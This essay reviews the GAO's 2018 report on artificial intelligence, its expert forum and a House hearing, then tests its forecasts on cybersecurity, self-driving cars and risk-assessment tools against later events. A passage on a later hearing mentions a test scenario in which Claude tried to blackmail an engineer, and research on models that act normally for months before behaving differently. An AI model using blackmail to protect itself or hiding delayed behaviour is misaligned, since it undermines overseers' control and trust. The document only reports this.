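# The US Government Accountability Office's 2018 technology assessment of artificial intelligence (GAO-18-142SP)

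## What is the report, how was it made, and what did it think AI was?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit, evaluation and investigative arm of Congress. It mostly checks how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes, but it also writes technology assessments, which explain a technology and its likely effects to lawmakers. GAO published one of these, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-18-142SP, 94 numbered pages), on 28 March 2018. The report is based mainly on a forum of experts that Gene Dodaro, who headed GAO as Comptroller General of the United States, convened in Washington on 6 and 7 July 2017. GAO chose cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services for closer study.

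The idea for the report seems to have come from GAO, although Congress requested it. According to page 88, GAO staff chose AI as a topic in consultation with Dodaro, who decided to hold a forum. GAO then briefed Republican and Democratic staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, who wrote a letter of request in support. GAO addressed the report to the committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, and its senior Democrat, Eddie Bernice Johnson.

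A forum report differs from a GAO audit. In an audit, GAO compares what an agency does with what it should do, and usually recommends changes. In 2016, for example, GAO found that the FBI had done only limited testing of its face recognition system and told it to improve (page 77). GAO called its work on the AI report a "nonaudit engagement". The evidence is mostly what experts said at the forum, and GAO states on pages 91 and 92 that it did not use this testimony to develop recommendations for agencies or to raise matters for Congress to consider. The report therefore contains no recommendations, only policy issues and research topics that participants thought deserved attention.

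### How GAO put it together

Work on the report began in January 2017. GAO analysts wrote four background profiles, one for each field. For each profile, they read the literature, interviewed people from industry, government and universities, and sent a draft to interested parties for correction. The report describes the profiles as material to stimulate discussion, neither comprehensive nor definitive (p. 89). Participants received them before the meeting, and GAO reprinted them as appendix IV, which takes up 30 pages, nearly a third of the report.

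GAO hired the National Academy of Sciences to help choose the participants. To make the selection more independent, the Academy drew up its own list before GAO added names, though GAO made the final decision. To count as an expert, a person needed a significant position in a relevant organisation, substantial publications on AI, or a record of speaking on expert panels about it.

The forum consisted of short talks, most of them seven minutes long, with open discussion after each group of talks. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, opened with a talk on why AI mattered now. Pairs of participants then commented on the four profiles. Kathleen Fisher, who chaired computer science at Tufts University, was one of the two who commented on cybersecurity, and Richard Berk, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the two who commented on criminal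 justice. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California gave the last talk of the first day, on using AI for real-world problems. On the second day, Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research spoke about accountability and fairness in machine learning, and Jack Clark, then director of strategy and communications at OpenAI, spoke about AI in the interest of humanity.

Afterwards GAO sent the participants an outline based on the transcript, incorporated their comments, asked some of them to clarify particular points, and later sent them a full draft. Two experts who had not attended, one on the technology and one on the economics, also reviewed the draft, as did six bodies with a stake in the subject, including the Departments of Defense, Transportation and Justice.

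This is a careful procedure for finding out what a group of people think, but it does not test whether they are right. Several details also limit what readers can conclude from the result.

GAO counts 21 expert participants, but appendix II lists 23 people as participants, plus Dodaro as host. Three of the 23 were GAO officials: Timothy Persons, the chief scientist; James-Christian Blockwood, a managing director; and Oliver Richard, the chief economist. Without them, the total is 20. GAO probably counted the people who gave substantive talks. The agenda lists exactly 21, including Richard but not Persons and Blockwood, who only welcomed the guests and introduced the sessions. If so, one of GAO's 21 experts was its own employee.

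GAO also asked every participant to sign a form about investments, income, positions and anything else that others might reasonably think affected their views. Five declared investments or positions that the information they gave might affect. GAO judged these conflicts immaterial because the group as a whole was balanced and the report would recommend nothing. That is a fair answer as far as recommendations go, but readers still can't tell whether a hopeful remark about a product came from someone who sells it, because GAO promised not to name speakers without their permission and named none. The people it interviewed outside the forum included the co-founder of PredPol, a predictive policing company; an adviser at the self-driving car firm Waymo; and a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

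GAO explains on page 13 that "forum participants" means more than one person contributed to a point. Two of the 21 are enough, and the phrase does not imply that the others agreed. GAO attributes many other points to "one participant", but does not always keep this distinction in the summary at the front, so the body of the report is a more reliable guide to how much support an idea had. For example, the summary says that forum participants emphasised the need to explore, among other things, a framework for sharing the costs and liabilities of security between manufacturers and users. On page 37, GAO attributes the same proposal to one participant.

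The profiles date from before the forum, so they were at least eight months old when the report was published. The main text includes some later material, such as a web page GAO consulted in December 2017.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the three waves

GAO noted on page 15 that no single definition of AI had universal acceptance, and offered two ways of dividing the field instead.

The first distinction is between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does particular tasks or supplies expertise in one domain. GAO's examples on page 10 are tax-preparation software, the robots of the time, and online chatbots that answer questions about a single product. General AI would match or exceed human intelligence across the range of contexts in which people act. GAO's only examples of it are fictional characters, the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the android Data from *Star Trek*. GAO wrote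 that machines had made considerable progress at beating people in specific domains, but "some observers believe that general AI is unlikely to be ...". The sentence appears on page 10 and again, almost unchanged, on page 16. In neither place does GAO identify the observers, attribute the view to forum participants, or cite a publication for it.

The second division comes from John Launchbury, whose 2016 presentation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sorted AI into three waves. GAO consulted Launchbury for the report. His scheme compares systems on their ability to perceive, learn, abstract and reason.

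In the first wave of AI, people write the rules. For example, programmers turn tax experts' knowledge of the tax code into software, which completes a return from the figures a user enters. Such a system reasons well because it follows the experts' logic, but it perceives and learns poorly and cannot work in domains it wasn't programmed for.

The second wave is statistical or machine learning, in which the system begins with data and infers its own rules for predicting an outcome. GAO's examples are voice-activated assistants, tools that help health workers with diagnosis, and self-driving vehicles. GAO said these systems had "nuanced classification and prediction capabilities" but no grasp of context and only minimal ability to reason (p. 17).

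Third-wave systems would combine the strengths of the first two waves, and would also adapt to context, form abstractions and explain their decisions to users. GAO's example is a ship that sails for a few months without human intervention, senses other vessels, keeps to sea lanes and carries out its tasks. Following Launchbury, GAO judged that this wave was only just beginning in 2018.

The scheme is easy to remember, and it gave lawmakers a reason to care about explanation. The boundaries between the waves are less clear than the diagram suggests. GAO put a self-driving car in the second wave and a self-steering ship in the third, but the only added ability it described for the ship was staying out for months. The scheme also implies a forecast that learning from data alone would not produce much reasoning and that something else would have to be added.

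GAO did describe one technique that suggested learned systems might become less narrow. In transfer learning (page 20), engineers first train a neural network on a broad task and then adapt it to a related one. A network that had already learned to recognise images in general needed fewer medical images to learn to diagnose diabetic eye disease, and it matched human specialists. GAO presented this as a way to save time and money in related domains.

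### The House hearing of June 2018

Three months after publication, two subcommittees of the House science committee held a hearing on AI. Its purpose was to understand the state of the technology and the difference between narrow and general intelligence, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018). Persons came to present GAO's report. He appeared alongside Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke for AI4ALL, an education charity.

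GAO's report credited a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "some observers", but two speakers at the House hearing gave similar forecasts without attribution. Persons (2018), in his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the report's sentence nearly word for word, along with the three waves and the ship. The spoken versions are in the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Barbara Comstock, who chaired the session, said before any witness had spoken that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". Persons then said that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all".

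Brockman disagreed but did not name a date. He told the subcommittees that AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might be within reach sooner than people commonly expected. His argument covered data, computing power and algorithms, the three things AI systems depend on.

Brockman said data was becoming less of an obstacle because new systems relied less on examples that people had labelled with the right answer. OpenAI had trained one of its recent networks on 7,000 books. He also said computing power was growing much faster than most people realised. OpenAI had found that the computation behind the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in a little over five years. At the pace of Moore's law, which he took as a doubling every 18 months, the increase would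 have been 12-fold. He expected the growth to continue for at least five more years with proven kinds of hardware.

Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, said that OpenAI did not know whether more computing, with modest improvements in algorithms, would be enough to reach AGI, and that "it seems unwise to be too confident in either direction". In his spoken testimony, he said that AGI could not be ruled out. This claim is harder to refute than a prediction and needs weaker evidence, since a steep rise in computing power shows that something is changing quickly but not where the change will stop.

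Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, noticed that the two witnesses differed and asked Brockman whether GAO had missed something. According to the transcript of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Brockman did not know the report well enough to comment on it and returned to the figures on computing. Persons replied that many people in the field were mildly sceptical about how fast general AI would come. He said that the problems were extremely complex and that human intelligence was hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined it. GAO's experts had talked more about AI helping people than replacing them.

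The underlying disagreement was over what counts as evidence. Persons reasoned from the difficulty of the goal and the mood of the field, while Brockman reasoned from a measured trend. OpenAI had also taken part in GAO's study the year before, as Brockman mentioned in his written statement, and Clark is listed in appendix II. Readers can't tell from the report whether Clark made a similar case at the forum.

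Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, thought GAO had done good work with a good set of experts, but said their opinions were a year old and already "sort of dated a little bit". He wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it technical advice until losing its funding in the 1990s.

In a podcast for the general public, transcribed in GAO's *Technology Assessment* (2018), Persons was asked for the one idea listeners should take away. "Be not afraid," he answered. He said that science fiction films were fun but not the reality, and that it was more appropriate to be "concerned but not overly concerned". GAO chose the four fields, he explained, because each represented a different kind of risk: to information, to life, to constitutional rights and to money. In criminal justice, he said, people would stay in charge of the higher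 decisions, which call for wisdom and knowledge "beyond what a machine can or will have".

### The picture in 2026

The statement about minimal reasoning is now the most outdated. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built on large language models, neural networks that developers train on enormous collections of text and then train further to solve problems and carry out tasks. Because they learn from data, they belong to the second wave by GAO's definition. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that no method can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially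 with the size of the table. In papers dated 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, according to GeekRadar (December 2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The models still had to find the proofs, which GAO's description hardly allowed for. A defender of the three waves could argue that a learned model working with Lean looks rather like the combination Launchbury expected, because Lean is a first-wave tool, with fixed rules that people wrote, but Lean only checks the proofs.

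Results on long practical tasks are more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, these agents can do far more than a system that classifies and predicts but barely reasons.

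People disagree about whether any of this amounts to general AI, and the answer depends heavily on the definition. GAO's definition requires human-level intelligence across the whole range of contexts in which people act, which on a natural reading includes physical ones. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires better than human performance at most economically valuable work, and agents that fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks do not clearly meet it. Someone who gives most weight to breadth of knowledge and to hard intellectual problems may well say that general AI already exists.

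The forecast of "decades" is therefore hard to score, because only eight years have passed and GAO said only that some people held this view. Comstock and Persons stated it without qualification at the hearing. Their statements look overconfident now, even if general AI has not arrived, because the distance to it has shrunk much faster than they implied. Brockman's refusal to rule it out has held up better, and so has his reasoning. The network trained on 7,000 books was the first of OpenAI's GPT models, which led to ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it first on plain text and then adapted it to particular tasks, applying to language the transfer learning that GAO describes on page 20.

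GAO's text mentions natural-language processing, translation and chatbots, but not large language models or the idea that one model trained on text might do all of these and much else. The omission is understandable, because the forum met 11 months before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

The other large omission is harder to excuse. The report does not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems, even though it uses HAL, a computer that turns on its crew, to illustrate general AI. A few remarks come close to the subject. On page 28, one participant warned that others could sabotage cars, security systems and weapons that depend on AI. On page 33, one participant wondered whether AI would become competent enough to manipulate people, especially vulnerable ones such as those with dementia. The closest remark is on page 40, where a participant imagined that someone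 programs an AI to learn to make money and it does so in a nefarious way. AI safety researchers would recognise this as a system pursuing a badly specified goal, but the participant was asking how to prosecute the creator when the law requires intent.

People were discussing the risk of losing control of AI at the time. At the June hearing, Comstock asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made. She called the idea far-fetched but added that scientists were discussing it. Brockman listed "machines pursuing goals that are mis-specified by their operator" among the ways AGI could cause harm.

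Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was a member of the 2018 energy subcommittee. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a later House hearing at which Dunn questioned Jack Clark, by then head of policy at Anthropic. Dunn asked about a test scenario in which the company's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on models that behave normally for months before acting differently. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn thanked him but said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

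## What did it expect for cybersecurity and automated vehicles, and what happened?

GAO's expectations for particular fields are easier to check than its remarks about general AI, because some include dates and numbers. Most of the detail on cybersecurity and vehicles is in the background profiles.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

In the cybersecurity profile (pages 59 to 64), GAO expected AI to save time in finding software weaknesses, patching them, detecting attacks, and defending against attacks in progress. Its first example was Mayhem, which won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find and patch flaws unaided. Mayhem hardened the software it was protecting, kept searching it for bugs that an attacker could use, and wrote code to fix those it found. In older intrusion detection, by contrast, people have to anticipate an attack and describe it in advance.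 GAO called Mayhem an expert system, which puts it in the first of Launchbury's three waves of AI, and wrote on page 5 that expert systems were still the most common kind in cybersecurity.

DARPA held a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built their systems around large language models and had to find and patch flaws in real projects written in C and Java, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found only 37%. In the final, they also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on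 average and spent about $152 per task.

The totals combine the results of seven systems, so any one system may not have done this well alone. The systems also worked outside the contest. DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important software, and they had found 83 by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The numbers grew much larger during 2026. In April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used the model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. After a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. Of those checked, about 91% were real, but only 62% were serious.

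In November OpenAI used a model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In one run the model confirmed and drafted patches for 948 flaws that would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. In *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, Kovacs (2026) calculated that this was roughly $1,280 per flaw. That figure is not comparable with DARPA's $152, which is a cost per task and was for different software.

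GAO listed finding flaws and patching them together, and did not foresee how far patching would fall behind. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to open-source projects. Some maintainers, already overloaded, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun and that some patches appear without public notice.

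By November, the first of those explanations was less convincing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Those totals had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it too has an interest in the subject. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's own figures as 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) had put the number verified through Glasswing at 129,000 or more. These totals clearly count different things, so they can't be added together. In both counts that include fixes, most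 of the flaws still had no confirmed patch.

Companies that own their code have done better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. GAO warned on page 62 that skilled people would remain a priority because they would have to supply training data and interpret results. People are still needed, as GAO expected, but the shortage in 2026 is of people to check reports and repair the software.

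### Detecting attacks

GAO's second example was a system that learns from an analyst. Software first ranks unusual events in records of users' online activity, without any examples of attacks to guide it (unsupervised learning). An analyst labels the top events as normal or as a particular type of attack. A second module learns from those labels (supervised learning) and predicts which new events are malicious. The cycle repeats, and the model improves as labels accumulate. In a footnote on page 61, GAO wrote that one such model had detected 85% of attacks in testing, roughly three times as many as unsupervised learning alone, with a fifth of the false positives.

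GAO did not name the model or cite a study, but the figures match those in Silicon Republic's *MIT reveals AI that can detect 85pc of cyberattacks*. That article covered *AI2*, a 2016 paper by Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues on a system of the same name. Five of its six authors worked at PatternEx, a security start-up, and the other worked at MIT. PatternEx's chief executive, Uday Veeramachaneni, was one of the two participants who commented on the cybersecurity profile at the forum. GAO also consulted the company's chief marketing officer and its chief data scientist, Ignacio Arnaldo, the paper's second author. The profile's only figures for how well such a system performs therefore came largely from a company with a product to promote. A reader could learn this only by finding the paper and comparing its authors with GAO's appendices.

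The figures are real, but "three times" is an average over very different situations. Veeramachaneni and colleagues tested the system on 3.6 billion lines of log data, and the benefit depended on how many events the analysts could examine each day. With 200 events a day, AI2 caught 86.8% of attacks and unsupervised learning caught 7.9%. With 1,000 a day, unsupervised learning caught 73.7%, but it raised false alarms on more than 22% of harmless events, compared with 4.4% for AI2. A firm with plenty of analysts would therefore detect few additional attacks with AI2 but save a lot of time. The limit of 200 events a day is probably more realistic because, as MIT News explained, security experts are busy and companies have abandoned systems that demand too much of them.

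An attacker might teach the wrong things to a system that keeps learning by feeding it misleading data, or might try different approaches until one gets through. GAO's third example, adversarial machine learning, aims to find such weaknesses before attackers do. Researchers build tools that try to trick the system as an attacker would, then advise the analyst on what to change. GAO cited one such tool by Ben Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne. It also cited work at Cornell University on a different weakness, which lets an outsider discover whether a model's training data included a particular record.

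### Attackers with AI

GAO warned in the profile that even with AI, cybersecurity defenders would still have to block every attempt, while an attacker would need to succeed only once (p. 62). It also expected attackers to automate, because the technology was commercially available around the world (p. 63). One forum participant said that designers should imagine clever attackers who also have access to AI (p. 46).

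In November 2026, Google attributed the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Google's chief threat analyst said attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. The tools often leave traces that defenders can recognise, and some of their attacks fail.

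That makes the backlog of patches more worrying than the number of flaws. AI helps defenders find a weakness before anyone else does, but they lose that advantage if the weakness becomes public and remains unpatched.

### How soon would cars drive themselves?

The vehicle profile (pages 65 to 72) includes a forecast with a date. GAO described progress using six levels of automation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had adopted from the Society of Automotive Engineers.

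| Level | What the automation does | Example given by GAO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond warnings | Conventional vehicle |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Controls both, while the driver watches the road | Tesla Autopilot |
| 3 | Controls both and watches the road, but may ask the driver to take over | Audi traffic jam pilot |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, with no need for a driver to take over | Driverless shuttle on a closed campus |
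| 5 | Does all the driving on all roads and in all conditions | Driverless taxi |

GAO reported that observers estimated vehicles performing most driving functions "could be five years away" and fully self-driving ones might be available in a decade (p. 65). It cited the consultancy McKinsey as an example and noted that predictions varied. The profile was dated 2017, so the estimated dates were 2022 and 2027.

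Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, with about 1,500 cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

Waymo's taxis match the example of level 5 in GAO's table, and by that measure level 5 arrived seven years early. By the definition, however, they are only level 4, because they drive only within areas that the company has chosen and prepared for, and the ten-year forecast still has a year to run. The definition is the better guide because "all roads and all conditions" is what makes level 5 hard, and a taxi service can avoid the difficult places. Even so, passengers in 2020 could ride in a car with nobody in the front seats, which most people in 2017 would have called self-driving.

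The five-year forecast is vaguer. Waymo met it, if a taxi service counts. Buyers of private cars waited longer. In 2020, Audi gave up on the traffic jam pilot listed in GAO's table. Mercedes-Benz won the first US approvals for a level 3 system in 2023, for use in slow traffic on certain motorways.

GAO anticipated this odd order, writing in a footnote on page 65 that fully self-driving cars might come before level 3 ones, depending on which problems engineers solved first. At level 3, a person can stop paying attention but must be able to take over safely at short notice. Another footnote (p. 69) mentions observers who doubted that anyone could design an adequate handover.

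### The bicycle

One forum participant said that "someday, an autonomous car is going to run over a bicycle" and that people would then want to inspect the black box to find out why (p. 33). On 18 March 2018, ten days before GAO published the remark, an autonomous Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, examined the car's records and reported in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classed her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would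 walk into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency action, to prevent needless hard braking, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

The safety operator at the wheel had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The car was a test vehicle, not a level 3 product, but the doubts about handing control back to a distracted person apply to both.

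GAO had worried in the profile that the basis for an AI system's decision might be "unknowable or untraceable" (p. 69), which would make it hard to assign fault. In this case, investigators could use the records to trace the failure to specific design choices. The records did not show why the perception software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, but investigators could still tell what Uber should have done differently. A system that learned the whole task of driving, without separate steps for labelling and prediction, might leave a less useful record.

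### Are the cars safer?

GAO repeated an "oft-cited statistic" from the Department of Transportation, that 94% of crashes can be tied to a human choice or error, which automated vehicles could reduce or eliminate (p. 67). The number comes from a 2015 NHTSA note by Santokh Singh, based on a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to it, and in 94% of cases that failure was the driver's. Singh cautioned that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. For example, a driver's failure to stop for a hazard may be the last failure before a crash, but bad road design may also have contributed.

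The department removed the claim from its website in 2022, after NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy criticised it. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had used the same survey to estimate that automated cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if their only advantages over people were seeing better and never becoming incapacitated. To prevent most of the rest, companies would have to program the cars to drive more cautiously than people choose to.

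Crash data from driverless cars are better evidence than either estimate. In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers. In a later paper in the same journal, covering 56.7 million miles through January 2025, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than for human drivers.

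Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers work for Waymo, and they had to adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are also too few to tell us much about deaths. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so we would expect fewer than one death if humans drove the same distance.

Waymo's record does not apply to other companies. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from its rival Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The crash was the kind of rare situation that GAO had called an "edge case" (p. 69), which testing may never include.

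### State and federal rules

One forum participant said that, without federal legislation on AI in automated vehicles, states had begun passing inconsistent and potentially confusing laws (p. 39). In the profile, GAO attributed a similar complaint to the industry (p. 72). A self-driving car is both the vehicle, which the federal government traditionally regulates, and the driver, which states traditionally regulate.

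In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules for how automated vehicles perform, but the Senate never passed its version. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on automated vehicles by the end of 2025. NHTSA used its existing powers to order companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving and level 2 systems, and it relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025. In 2022 it rewrote its rules on protecting occupants to allow for vehicles without a steering wheel. GAO had noted on page 69 that federal safety standards assume a human driver, and the new rules dealt with part of that problem.

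The patchwork of state rules has therefore lasted. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department and, for paid rides, from its utilities commission. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017 and required little of companies itself until 2025, when it passed a law requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless services. Waymo has managed to operate in both states, so the differences have been a burden but haven't kept it out. Weak rules were also a safety problem. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death.

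## What did it expect for criminal justice and finance, and what happened?

GAO expected people to keep making the decisions in criminal justice, unlike in driving. The profile (pages 73 to 79) covers three uses of AI in which software does part of the analysis and passes the result to a police officer or a judge. Its figures come from outside studies. In 2016, 20 of the 50 largest police departments used software to predict where crime would happen, and 11 more were considering it. About one in four state and local agencies could run face recognition searches, on their own system or someone else's. Courts and prisons had about 60 risk assessment tools, which score how likely a person is to miss court or reoffend. These tools were only beginning to use machine learning.

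GAO acknowledged on page 78 that there was little evidence on how, "if at all", AI was improving the field. Much more evidence is available now, especially on risk assessment.

### A simulation of bail decisions

The most optimistic figure in the profile comes from a simulation in which a machine-learning tool cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime (p. 75). *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied bail decisions, in which a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail.

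The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants who faced this decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on some of the records to estimate each defendant's chance of failing to appear in court, using age, the current charge and past criminal record, but not race. They then simulated releasing a separate group of defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest.

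The judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 11.3% of all defendants were released and then missed court. The model would have cut missed appearances by about a quarter while releasing the same share. Alternatively, it could have kept missed appearances at the judges' level while jailing 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%, which is the 42% reduction.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated it from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. This estimate would mislead if judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show, so the researchers also tried the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court. Under that assumption, the reduction in jailing shrank to about 19%.

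Another test did not require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. They could have drawn all of these extra people from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. This is good evidence that judges misjudge risk, whatever the exact size of the possible gain.

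GAO's summary left out some important limits. "Crime" in the New York simulation means failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. The detailed results for violent crime come from the version of the simulation that held jailing constant. In a national dataset covering 40 urban counties, where the model also predicted rearrest, the possible reduction in jailing was 24.5%.

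GAO also presented the 42% as an example of how machine learning could improve sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues warned against applying the figure that way. Judges must also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse when sentencing, so predicting reoffending more accurately does not by itself lead to better sentences.

### Biased compared with what?

One forum participant warned that biased data would produce biased results (p. 24), and cited a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. ProPublica obtained the scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The overall error rate was similar for black and white defendants. But among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had classified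 black defendants as high-risk more often, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019). ProPublica's figures were about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and in each group 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, so 40% of the 50 people who won't reoffend get a high-risk label. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who won't reoffend.

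Before the forum met, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and a separate team including Kleinberg had proved that this conflict is general. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot be fair by all of these measures at once. GAO does not mention the conflict on page 24 or in the profile, although it matters greatly to a legislator who wants to require "fair" tools. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because it depends partly on whom the police watch.

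Another participant replied that AI should be compared with what courts and police do now, so a tool is worth having if it reduces bias and error, even if some of both remain. Research by Kleinberg and colleagues gives this view some support. Their basic model would have left the share of the jail population that was black or Hispanic almost unchanged, at 90.1% compared with 88.9% under the judges, and they found that an adjusted version could lower both that share and crime. But if judges are free to ignore a model, its output doesn't show how using it would change current practice.

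### What judges did with the scores

The simulation assumed that judges would always follow the model, but real judges don't. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. They were lenient with young defendants with high scores, for example, and used the scores less over time, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

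The leniency may have been deliberate rather than a misreading of the score. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less to blame, and some judges may share that view.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge saw the formula's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Seeing it raised agreement with the formula by about 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions more accurate. The judge went against the formula in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would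 have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

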